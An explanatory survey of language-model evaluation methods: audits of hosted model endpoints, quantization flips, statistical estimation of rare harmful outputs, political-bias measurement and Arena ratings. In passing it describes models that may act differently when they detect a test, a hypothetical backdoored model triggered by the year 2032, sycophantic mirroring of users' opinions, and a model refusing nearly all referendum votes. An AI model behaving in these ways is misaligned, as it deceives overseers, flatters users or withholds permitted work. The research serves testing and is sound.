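In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints, each a Llama model served by one of nine companies. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the FP16 version of Meta's weights. Eleven did, including all four from Perplexity, whose answers seemed less varied than the original's. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All the endpoints from Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed.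 Gao and colleagues did not share the results with any host before publication.

The test shows that a host's output differs, but not why. The host might have compressed the weights, added a hidden watermark to the text or applied a setting incorrectly. The test also doesn't show that the answers are worse, since distance explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on HumanEval. An endpoint that passes may still have changes too small to detect in a few hundred answers.

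Later audits suggest the problem persists, though partly for other reasons. *KBF* (2026) audits eleven platforms that resell access to models and flags 12 of 42 endpoints. Ten of the 12 were supposed to be Claude Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive models in the audit, so some resellers may be substituting cheaper models.

Developers have begun to supply their own checks. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduces a tool for testing whether a host runs its Kimi models correctly. The paper also lists the developer's own scores and the settings used, such as 98.4% on AIME 2025 at temperature 1, averaged over 32 runs, with up to 98,304 tokens per answer. Some errors come from files that accompany the weights. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, which concerns Kimi K2's ability to call software tools, advises users to download a version with a corrected chat template.

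### Compressed models and flipped answers

Hosts and individual users often save memory through quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 at 4 bits. Developers of quantization methods usually show that accuracy on standard tests hardly changes.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) measured flips, the share of questions whose answers go from right to wrong or from wrong to right when a model is quantized. Across six quantization schemes and seven tests, accuracy stayed within about 2% of the original model's, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

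Many wrong answers become right because models are usually less certain when they are wrong. On MMLU, the average gap between the probabilities of Llama 2 70B Chat's top two options was 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers change more easily. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

Suppose a model with those rates gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. Compression turns 30 right answers into wrong ones. It also changes 53 of the 400 wrong answers, and if 40% of those change to the correct option, 21 become right. Accuracy falls only from 60.0% to 59.1%, even though 51 answers (5.1%) have switched between right and wrong. Perplexity can also hide changes, because increases in some tokens' probabilities offset decreases in others'.

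On GSM8K, where the model writes out its solution, 12% to 30% of answers flipped. Compression may not have caused all of these flips, since 19% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers to such questions flipped when only the 16-bit format changed. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a better measure, used in recent work on two decision models. It counts only the flips beyond the number caused by restarting the software or changing the batch.

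Dutta and colleagues argue that flips are a sign of worse performance elsewhere. They had GPT-4 grade conversations from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part prompts. The original Llama 2 70B scored 7.43 out of 10, and its compressed versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23. But some compressed versions of smaller models scored higher than the originals, which the researchers attribute to noise in the grading. They acknowledge that flips need not make a model visibly worse at a particular job.

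Averages can hide changes in behavior as well as in accuracy. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) compares answers before and after quantization to questions designed to reveal prejudice. Averaged over models and methods, 12.3% of responses to 96 questions about bisexual people switched between biased and unbiased, but the net change was only 1.1 percentage points. Uncertain responses switched more often.

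Anyone who has both sets of weights can predict how many tokens will change. Almeida Felicio compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with the originals, giving both the same preceding text at every step. If p and q are their probabilities for the next token, the total variation between them is

TV = ½ × Σ |p(token) − q(token)|

Total variation distance, averaged over a text, was close to the flip rate, which is the share of positions at which the top token changed. The median ratio was 1.05, so an average distance of 0.04 means that about 4% of the top tokens will change. KL divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions, is reported more often but was less reliable for comparing results across models and texts. When two compressed models had clearly different flip rates, KL divergence ranked them in the wrong order in 11% of cases, and total variation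 did so in 1%. Neither measure shows whether the new tokens are better or worse.

### How much the weights determine

Hardware closely approximates the probabilities that the weights define, but when two logits are nearly equal, a small error can change which word greedy decoding picks.

Averages over sampled answers vary much less between configurations than scores at temperature zero. When Yuan and colleagues sampled answers to AIME 2024 at a temperature of 0.7, the two reasoning models' averages over 16 runs had standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.7 points across six BF16 configurations. With 64 runs, these fell to 0.9 and 0.4. Sampling alone produces about this much variation, so changing the configuration seems to have mostly the same effect as changing the random seed.

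When evaluators run the original weights themselves and fix the prompt, the sampling settings and the length limit, the weights largely determine the average score, but not the score of a single greedy run. A quantized copy has different weights, even if its host sells it under the original name. A host that cuts off answers changes the score without changing the weights.

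## Estimating the probability of a rare output

Averages over sampled answers show how a model usually behaves, but not what it does once in a million answers. A chatbot that handles a billion requests will give a one-in-a-million answer about a thousand times. If that answer reveals a customer's password, the company needs to know how often to expect it.

### Zero failures in 10,000 trials

Suppose testers send a chatbot 10,000 prompts and it never reveals a password. If the true probability of a failure is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1−p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

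(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1−p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability p solves (1−p)^n = 0.05. The bound is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1−p) is close to −p when p is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. For 10,000 trials the bound is 3 in 10,000, which still allows 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering it to one in a billion would take three billion trials without a failure, and the test prompts would have to resemble the ones that users send.

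Measuring a failure rate takes even more trials than bounding it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu et al., 2026) calculates that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million trials.

### One string and all strings of a kind

The logits give the exact probability of one given string after one given prompt, even if it is as low as 10⁻⁴⁰. The probability that the model will reveal the password in some wording, to some user, is

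P(behavior) = Σₓ D(x) × Σ_y p(y | x) × B(y)

Here D(x) is the probability that a user sends prompt x, and B(y) is 1 if output y reveals the password and 0 otherwise. The inner sum has one term for every possible output, which is already far too many terms to add up, and the outer sum repeats it for every possible prompt.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a version of this problem without the inner sum. They estimated how often a chosen token is the model's top prediction on random prompts from a precisely defined distribution. The model has only one top prediction for each prompt, so only the sum over prompts remains.

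"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" used small transformers with one, two and four layers and eight prompt distributions, including one of hexadecimal characters. It measured each token's probability by running 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts per distribution, then tested whether methods that need less compute could estimate the probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. A one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, so the measured values for the rarest tokens are rough estimates.

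### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws prompts from a different distribution, Q, in which the target output is more common, and then corrects for the change:

1. Choose a Q that favors prompts likely to produce the target.
2. Draw n prompts from Q and run the model on each.
3. Give each prompt that produces the target a weight of D(x)/Q(x), and every other prompt a weight of zero.
4. Average the weights.

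Suppose one prompt in a million contains a trigger, and half the prompts with that trigger produce the target. The true probability is 5 × 10⁻⁷, so ordinary sampling would need about two million prompts to find one case. If we sample instead from a distribution Q that includes the trigger in half of its prompts, 1,000 draws will produce about 250 cases, each with a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁶. The estimate is then 250 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ / 1,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁷, which matches the true probability.

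Suppose a second trigger also appears in one prompt in a million and always produces the target, but appears in only one in 10,000 prompts drawn from Q. The true probability is then 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. About 90% of the time, 1,000 draws will miss the second trigger, and the estimate will be a third of the true value. If the trigger appears once, its weight of 0.01 raises the estimate to seven times the true value. The method is right on average, but most single runs give an estimate that is too low, and the error can't be detected from their samples.

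Wu and Hilton built Q in two ways. One uses gradients to estimate how changing each token of the prompt would affect the target's logit, then makes the tokens expected to raise it more likely at each position. The other takes a random walk through prompts, changing them a little at a time and favoring those with a higher target logit.

### Activation extrapolation

Activation extrapolation records the model's internal activations, or its logits, on ordinary prompts and fits a simple distribution to them. It then calculates how often the target would have the highest logit under that distribution, so it doesn't need a prompt that produces the target.

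Wu and Hilton's main version is called Quadratic Logit Decomposition. According to the conference slides, *Estimating Rare Language Model Outputs*, it splits each of n logit vectors into a part along one important direction and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder to make n² artificial vectors, and counts how often the target has the highest logit.

In a simplified case with three prompts, the target's logits might be 2, 4 and 6, and the highest rival logits 5, 6.5 and 9, respectively. The target's logit is lower than the rival's on every prompt. Pairing each target logit with each rival logit gives nine combinations, and the target's is higher in only one of them (6 against 5), so the estimated probability is 1/9.

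This assumes that the two parts vary independently. In the example, the target's logit is high only when the competing tokens' logits are high too, so the combination that would produce the target may never occur. The real method first transforms the activations to make them uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

### Accuracy on the small transformers

Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and that both did better than ordinary sampling.

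Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities. Someone with a new question would therefore probably get less accurate estimates. Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison on 256 target tokens without the adjustment. Importance sampling often found no prompt that produced the rarest tokens, so its estimate was zero. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

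One method replaces a rare event with a series of more common ones. If 1 in 100 activations passes a first threshold, 1 in 100 of those passes a second and 1 in 100 of those passes a third, the probability of passing all three is one in a million. At each stage, the program discards the activations below the threshold, copies the others and varies the copies slightly. The starting activations come from a fitted distribution, so a poor fit still biases the result.

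Which method ranks first depends on how one penalizes errors. Wu and Hilton's main measure was the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability p and an estimate e is

loss = p/e − ln(p/e) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to overestimate, so it beat Parulekar and Liu's method under this measure. But under a measure that penalizes both errors equally, their method did better on all three models. A developer looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer overestimates, but false alarms take up time that testers could spend on real problems.

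In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) argued that methods that examine a model's internals are more promising, despite the earlier results. One example was a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, a trigger that a search through prompts might never find.

### Rare outputs of larger models

Importance sampling works well on larger models when failures are concentrated in certain kinds of input. Kim and colleagues generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. In a problem about juggling balls, about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Their program learns which values cause failures and samples them more often. In the best case, it needed 1/156 as many runs as ordinary sampling for an equally precise estimate. On one problem, two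 models that were both right more than 99.9% of the time had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead estimated the inner sum for one prompt at a time. They asked five chat models 313 questions that the models should refuse. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. Over 10,000 sampled answers per question, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the questions, and Qwen did so for 63.9%.

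To avoid sampling so many answers, Angell and colleagues altered the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this altered version and gave each harmful answer the weight

weight = p(answer | original model) / p(answer | altered model)

The logits give both probabilities exactly. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

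Long answers make the importance weights unstable, because each weight is a product of probability ratios, one for every token. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% in the same direction at each of 200 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of about 17,000. As one remedy, Angell and colleagues let the altered model write only the beginning of the answer and had the original model finish it.

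In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), Yang, Mittal and colleagues estimated much lower probabilities by training a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often while penalizing it for moving too far from the original. They tested more than 300 events whose probabilities they could check independently, such as whether certain tokens appear in the output. For GPT-2 events rarer than one in 10 million, the method used 128 samples per estimate after training, and 95% of repeated estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. Including training, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. The training requires a smooth score for how close an output is to the event, which is easier to write for a particular token than for something like bad medical advice.

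Angell and colleagues used a judge model to decide which answers were harmful, and they acknowledge that judges make mistakes. These mistakes matter more when the behavior is rare. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 will appear to fail about 100 times as often as it really does. More samples would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

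### Forecasts from the highest probabilities

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures how likely each prompt in a small sample is to produce an unwanted output, then uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast the highest one among many more prompts. A prompt with a 0.01% chance of producing an unwanted output will almost certainly not produce one in a single try, but its probability can still contribute to the forecast.

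They converted each prompt's probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, they assumed that for high scores

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one prompt in n exceeds:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

The slope a is negative, so the score rises with n. Converting back to probabilities gives a power law, −ln p(n) = C × n^(−c), where c = −1/a and C = exp(b/a). For an imaginary model with c = 0.1, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by 0.79:

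| Number of prompts, n | −ln p | Probability that one prompt in n exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.6 | 0.0009% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 5.8 | 0.3% |
| 10,000,000 | 3.7 | 2.6% |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the maximum of many independent values often follows one of three standard distributions. Jones and colleagues assumed that the maximum score follows one of these, the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail gives a straight line in the formula above.

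"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" reports tests of forecasts of whether Claude models would give out dangerous chemical and biological information. Samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts were used to forecast the highest probability of such an output among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts were more accurate with larger samples, and 86% were within a factor of ten when 900 prompts were used to forecast for 90,000.

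For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes a single pass but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 to 500 answers to each prompt and searched them for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, partly because an estimate from a hundred samples can't fall between zero and 1%, so the highest values had less room to vary.

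An output that is rare on any one prompt can be likely across many prompts. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the output, the chance that at least one produces it is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk from samples of 1,000 prompts, and their forecasts were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

### Prompts that the sample lacks

The forecast assumes that the sample and the later prompts come from the same distribution, but it can fail even when they do. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 belongs to an unusual kind that the model handles badly. A million later prompts will include about ten of these, but a sample of 1,000 has a 1% chance of including any, so the line will almost certainly be fitted without data on them.

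*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen to show a large error, it used 250 prompts to predict the highest probability among 2,050 others from the same collection and was too low by a factor of about 60.

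The proposed remedy is to train the model until its highest scores follow the line. In two artificial tasks, including a game in which a model must keep a password secret, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of between 14 and 60. The method could help a developer who is still training a model, but not an outside evaluator, who has to measure the model as it is.

Small changes in wording can also change the probability greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each of their questions 25 times, without trying to get around refusals. For one question, paraphrasing raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B from about one in eight million to 28%. Even a precise estimate for one prompt may therefore not predict how often the model gives harmful answers when users ask the same question in their own words.

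Any overall probability depends on the prompt distribution, D(x). In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generated prompts from the vocabulary of a second model and estimated how often twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, would give extremely long responses. The estimates varied substantially with the second model used, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in actual use. Prompts from a model's past users would be more realistic, as Jones and colleagues suggest, but people may use a more capable model for new purposes, and attackers change their prompts when the old ones stop working.

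## Measuring political opinions by questionnaire and by free text

A chatbot has clearly failed if it reveals a password even once, but a model that agrees that the rich pay too little tax is neither right nor wrong. Researchers therefore try to measure a disposition, which is a tendency to take the same side whenever an issue comes up. Many have given models questionnaires written for people and used the answers to assign a position such as "left-libertarian".

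A model's score on a political questionnaire describes a trait of the model only if three conditions hold. The model must take the same position when the wording changes. Its positions must also agree across formats, so that a model that ticks "agree" also argues in favor when it writes an essay. Finally, the score must predict behavior in use, such as which arguments the model includes in a speech a user requests.

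### The Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. The answers place the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that 10 of the 12 earlier papers that gave this test to language models had used prompts designed to force a choice. They ran ten models at temperature zero, first without forcing a choice and then with four increasingly forceful prompts. The mildest added "Only answer with the label", and the strongest added a claim that otherwise the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die.

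| Model | Valid answers, unforced | Valid answers, forced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (two versions) | 0% | few or none |
| GPT-3.5 (two versions) | at most 1 of 62 | at least 80.6% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 6.5% | more with plain instructions, few with threats |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 45.2% | more with plain instructions, few with threats |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 75.8% | 100% |

In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, 63 argued for both sides, 22 argued for one side and only 6 refused outright. Forcing the model to pick an option therefore replaces a balanced answer, which may be its normal behavior, with a choice it would not otherwise have made.

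Röttger and colleagues then reworded the opening question in ten ways, for example replacing "opinion" with "view", and tested the two most compliant models. Both always landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, but their positions within it varied considerably. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis under one wording, and −3.2 and −4.4 under another. The gap between those two positions is larger than the gap between the test's placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Across the wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral to 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view".

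Finally, the models had to write free text, such as a blog post that took a clear stance on the proposition. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same on 23. No proposition changed in the opposite direction. This suggests that the format affected the models' general readiness to agree, regardless of the proposition's politics. Survey researchers have the same problem with people who tend to agree with any statement. Free-text answers were slightly more stable across wordings, but GPT-3.5 still contradicted itself on 13 propositions and Mistral on 10.

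### Probabilities of "agree" and "disagree"

An evaluator with access to the logits can skip the written answer and compare the probabilities of "Agree" and "Disagree" as the next token. Suppose that, after a proposition about taxes, a model gives "Agree" a probability of 0.03 and "Disagree" 0.01, and spreads the remaining 0.96 over openings such as "As an AI". Rescaling the first two to sum to 1 gives an agreement score of 0.75, with no sampling error.

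Changing one word of the question might change the two probabilities to 0.01 and 0.03, which give an equally exact score of 0.25. If the model were allowed to keep writing, it might argue for both sides. If a user asked it for a speech on taxes, the speech might oppose the proposition. All of this would be consistent with the 0.75, which describes one token after one prompt. The score is precise, but it meets none of the three conditions for a trait.

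Wang and colleagues compared first tokens with written answers on 414 questions from US opinion surveys, as they had on MMLU. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the most probable option letter differed from the written answer 66.2% of the time, partly because the model often refused to answer. For the 70B version, the figure was 13.3%. But when the prompt included a dummy example ending in "Answer: C", the 70B model's most probable letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under another instruction. The options appeared in ten different orders, so C didn't correspond to any particular opinion.

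*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) compared models' adjusted answers to a US census survey with the answers of people in the whole country and in individual states. The models' answers were much closer to an even spread over the options than to the answers of the country or any state.

### Cultural values

Researchers have used the same methods to match models with national cultures. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from international surveys. They changed only the order of the options, from ascending to descending, and whether the model replied with a number or with words. The average shift in a model's answers was often larger than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

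They also had models compare job application letters rewritten to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the models' preferences on three of six cultural dimensions, and changing the number of points on the rating scale did so on five, but preferences about hierarchy hardly changed.

Khan and colleagues tested whether a few values predict the rest by having the models answer a survey as people from 65 countries, then grouping the countries by their scores. Groups based on only a few of the six dimensions matched the groups based on all six little better than chance. Human data gave a similar result, so this is a weakness of short cultural questionnaires in general.

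Steering the models by prompt also worked poorly. When told to answer like people from a given country, the models gave answers that were on average 6.1 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. An optimized prompt reduced the ratio to 1.9. Part of the gap may come from comparing a model's single choices with national averages, since a typical German's answers would also differ from the German average.

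Mazeika and colleagues claimed that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality, after making the model choose which country's people to save. Khan and colleagues later also got an unequal ranking of 11 countries with a four-point scale that had no neutral option. When they added one, GPT-4o chose "no preference" in every comparison.

This refutes the claim that GPT-4o consistently states such a preference, but it doesn't prove that the model treats everyone equally. Training may have taught it to choose the neutral option without removing a tendency that would affect decisions such as how it ranks requests for aid. Only a test of such decisions could show whether the tendency remains. Khan and colleagues accept that stable preferences may exist in narrower settings.

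### Questionnaire answers and votes

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) tested whether models' questionnaire answers predict their choices on concrete policies. In the first part, 66 models answered questions from Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with candidates. In the second, leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referenda, usually after reading the official summary. The analysis covers eight of these leading models and excludes Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused nearly all the votes in the main test.

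On Smartvote, the models agreed most with left-wing parties. The correlation between how far right a party is and how much a model agreed with it averaged −0.77 across the eight models. On the referenda, the correlation averaged +0.34, and most models agreed best with center and center-right parties.

A general tendency to reject proposals explains part of the change. Grok 4.20 voted yes on 3 of the 48 referenda, rejecting 91% of the proposals that progressives supported and 94% of those that conservatives supported. Left-wing parties recommended yes more often, so a model that rejects nearly every proposal will look further right on referenda. The switch from a four-point scale to yes-or-no answers may also have contributed.

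A model's position on Smartvote did not predict which parties it sided with in the referenda. This is weaker evidence than the change in the average, because eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship and their Smartvote positions were too similar to predict much from.

Some models also voted differently in different languages. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four Swiss national languages on 98% of the referenda, while Mistral Large did so on only 50%. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) found that significant differences between five Western languages were rare. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports shifts of 0.5 to 0.8 points on a political compass, but models told to play a left-libertarian usually stayed closer to that region than to its opposite in every language. Whether a position stays the same across languages thus depends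 on the model and on how precisely the position is defined.

### Political slant in ordinary requests

The best evidence for stable dispositions comes from texts that users might actually request. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) combined 3,916 writing requests from real conversations, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues in neutral, positive and negative versions. They then tested eight models with 1,000 of the writing requests.

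Under neutral wording, each model took a single stance in at least half of its texts on at least 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 issues, staying mostly neutral on 69 and writing mostly for or against on 111, including some that nearly everyone agrees on, such as domestic violence. Half is a low threshold, but the result holds across a very wide range of wordings. The more positively GPT-4o-mini wrote about an issue by default, the harder it was to make it write negatively. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of 20 issues with data on US voters, although the voters were volunteers on a website.

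*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) used four methods, and all of them placed chat models left of center on average. One compared the models' word choices with those of US legislators. Two used GPT-4o-mini to classify the models' policy recommendations and their tone toward 290 public figures. The fourth used three questionnaires. Base models, which have had no chat training, scored in the center on the questionnaires but leaned mildly left on the other methods. Rozado suggests that base models' incoherent answers added noise to the questionnaire results.

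Even realistic requests can slant the responses. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared fill-in-the-blank prompts with ones that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in the style of real users. Three other models rated GPT 5.4 mini's responses from −2 to +2. On climate change, where −2 means fully siding with urgent action, responses to neutral requests for information scored −1.63 with the templates and −0.39 with the more natural prompts.

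The templates included the phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which suggests that a response is needed. Across 18 neutral combinations of topic and task, the templates' average distance from neutral was 0.48, compared with 0.07 for the natural prompts. Much of the apparent slant therefore came from the questions. Chalkidis notes that some models can also distinguish tests from ordinary use and may act differently when tested.

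The natural prompts still revealed a lean when the user took a side. Requests for information that favored more immigration moved GPT 5.4 mini's answers 0.78 points in that direction, while those favoring restrictions left them almost exactly neutral. A model can thus look balanced on neutral questions but follow users more readily in one direction than the other.

### Arguments and instructions

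Conversations can also change a model's position. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through four-stage role-play scenarios, and no model's average moved by more than 8.5 points on a 200-point scale. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested 13 models and found larger effects from direct pressure. The median model mirrored the user's opinion on 50.0% of topics when asked directly and on 78.9% in a debate, though Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 largely resisted this pressure.

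In *MillStone* (2025), a single argument shifted the stance of eight of the nine models by more than 50% on at least one issue. A questionnaire therefore may not predict what a model tells a user later in a conversation. The models may still have had an initial disposition, since it is reasonable to change position after a good argument.

Estimates of how much the choice of model affects measured political opinions can differ widely. According to *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026), the instructions placed before a conversation explained 88% of the variation on an economic axis and 93% on a social one, while the choice of model explained less than 3%. Barmettler cites a study by Sakhawat and colleagues in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation and phrasing less than 2%.

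Both can be right, because the shares depend on what the researchers vary. The instructions in the first study deliberately covered the whole political range, while rephrasing doesn't change the political content. A model may have a fairly stable default position and still adopt almost any other when told to.

### The companies' own tests

In July 2025, a US executive order sought to keep "woke" AI out of government, but Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that it was unclear how companies could comply. OpenAI and Anthropic published their own tests that autumn, neither of which places a model on a left-right scale.

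OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, which cover 100 topics from five political angles each. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults, such as covering only one side or presenting a political opinion as the model's own. Under this standard, choosing "agree" on the Political Compass could count as bias, while GPT-4's unwillingness to choose could count as a good answer.

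GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier ones, and strongly worded liberal questions caused more bias than strongly worded conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in actual use showed signs of political bias. That is a percentage of all responses, including those about cooking and code. If one response in 100 concerned politics, up to 1% of the political responses could be biased.

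Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as essays for and against the same policy, and checks whether the model helps equally well with both. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Some models ran with their usual standing instructions and others without, which Anthropic acknowledges can affect the results. The test is close to real use, but it doesn't measure a model's default stance. A model could write equally good essays for both sides and still favor one when the user doesn't specify a side.

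Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the main results. It agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the even-handedness judgments, while human graders agreed with each other on only 85% in a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude's grades came from next-token probabilities and GPT-5's from written output, so the two could not use exactly the same threshold. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes counted a pair as even-handed when one response was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

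## Human votes and model judges as measures of quality

Most of what people ask a chatbot for, such as advice or a speech, has no answer key. An evaluator can instead ask people which of two answers they prefer, or have a language model choose. The best-known collection of human preferences comes from Chatbot Arena, a free website that opened in April 2023. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Visitors compare answers rather than grade them because thousands of strangers would not grade by the same standard. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes. The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena.

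### How votes become ratings

A model's share of wins depends on which opponents it met, so the Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It gives each AI model a strength ξ, and the probability that A beats B depends only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ξ_A − ξ_B)))

The software chooses the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. It counts a tie as half a win for each side. The published ratings stretch the strengths onto the scale that chess players use, on which every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. For a lead of d points,

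P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is 0.56, and 1/1.56 is 0.64.

| Lead in points | Share of votes won |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A model that leads another by 100 points still loses more than a third of their contests, and the top models are often much closer. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched 57,477 Arena votes for those that most affected the rankings. Removing two votes changed the top model from one preview version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the new leader had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

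This is less serious than it sounds, because the two versions were nearly tied and Huang and colleagues looked for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking, not typical ones. By the same test, removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changes the top team in the NBA. The sensible response is to stop treating neighboring ranks as different. Arena now shows a range beside each rank, from the best to the worst position that the models' confidence intervals allow.

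### What a single rating assumes

One rating per model can summarize votes accurately only if the win rates for different pairs are consistent with each other. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A must be 200 points above C and beat it 76% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two. Real votes may not follow this pattern. Suppose a third of voters rank three models in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the votes. The best-fitting ratings are all equal, so they wrongly predict an even split for every pair.

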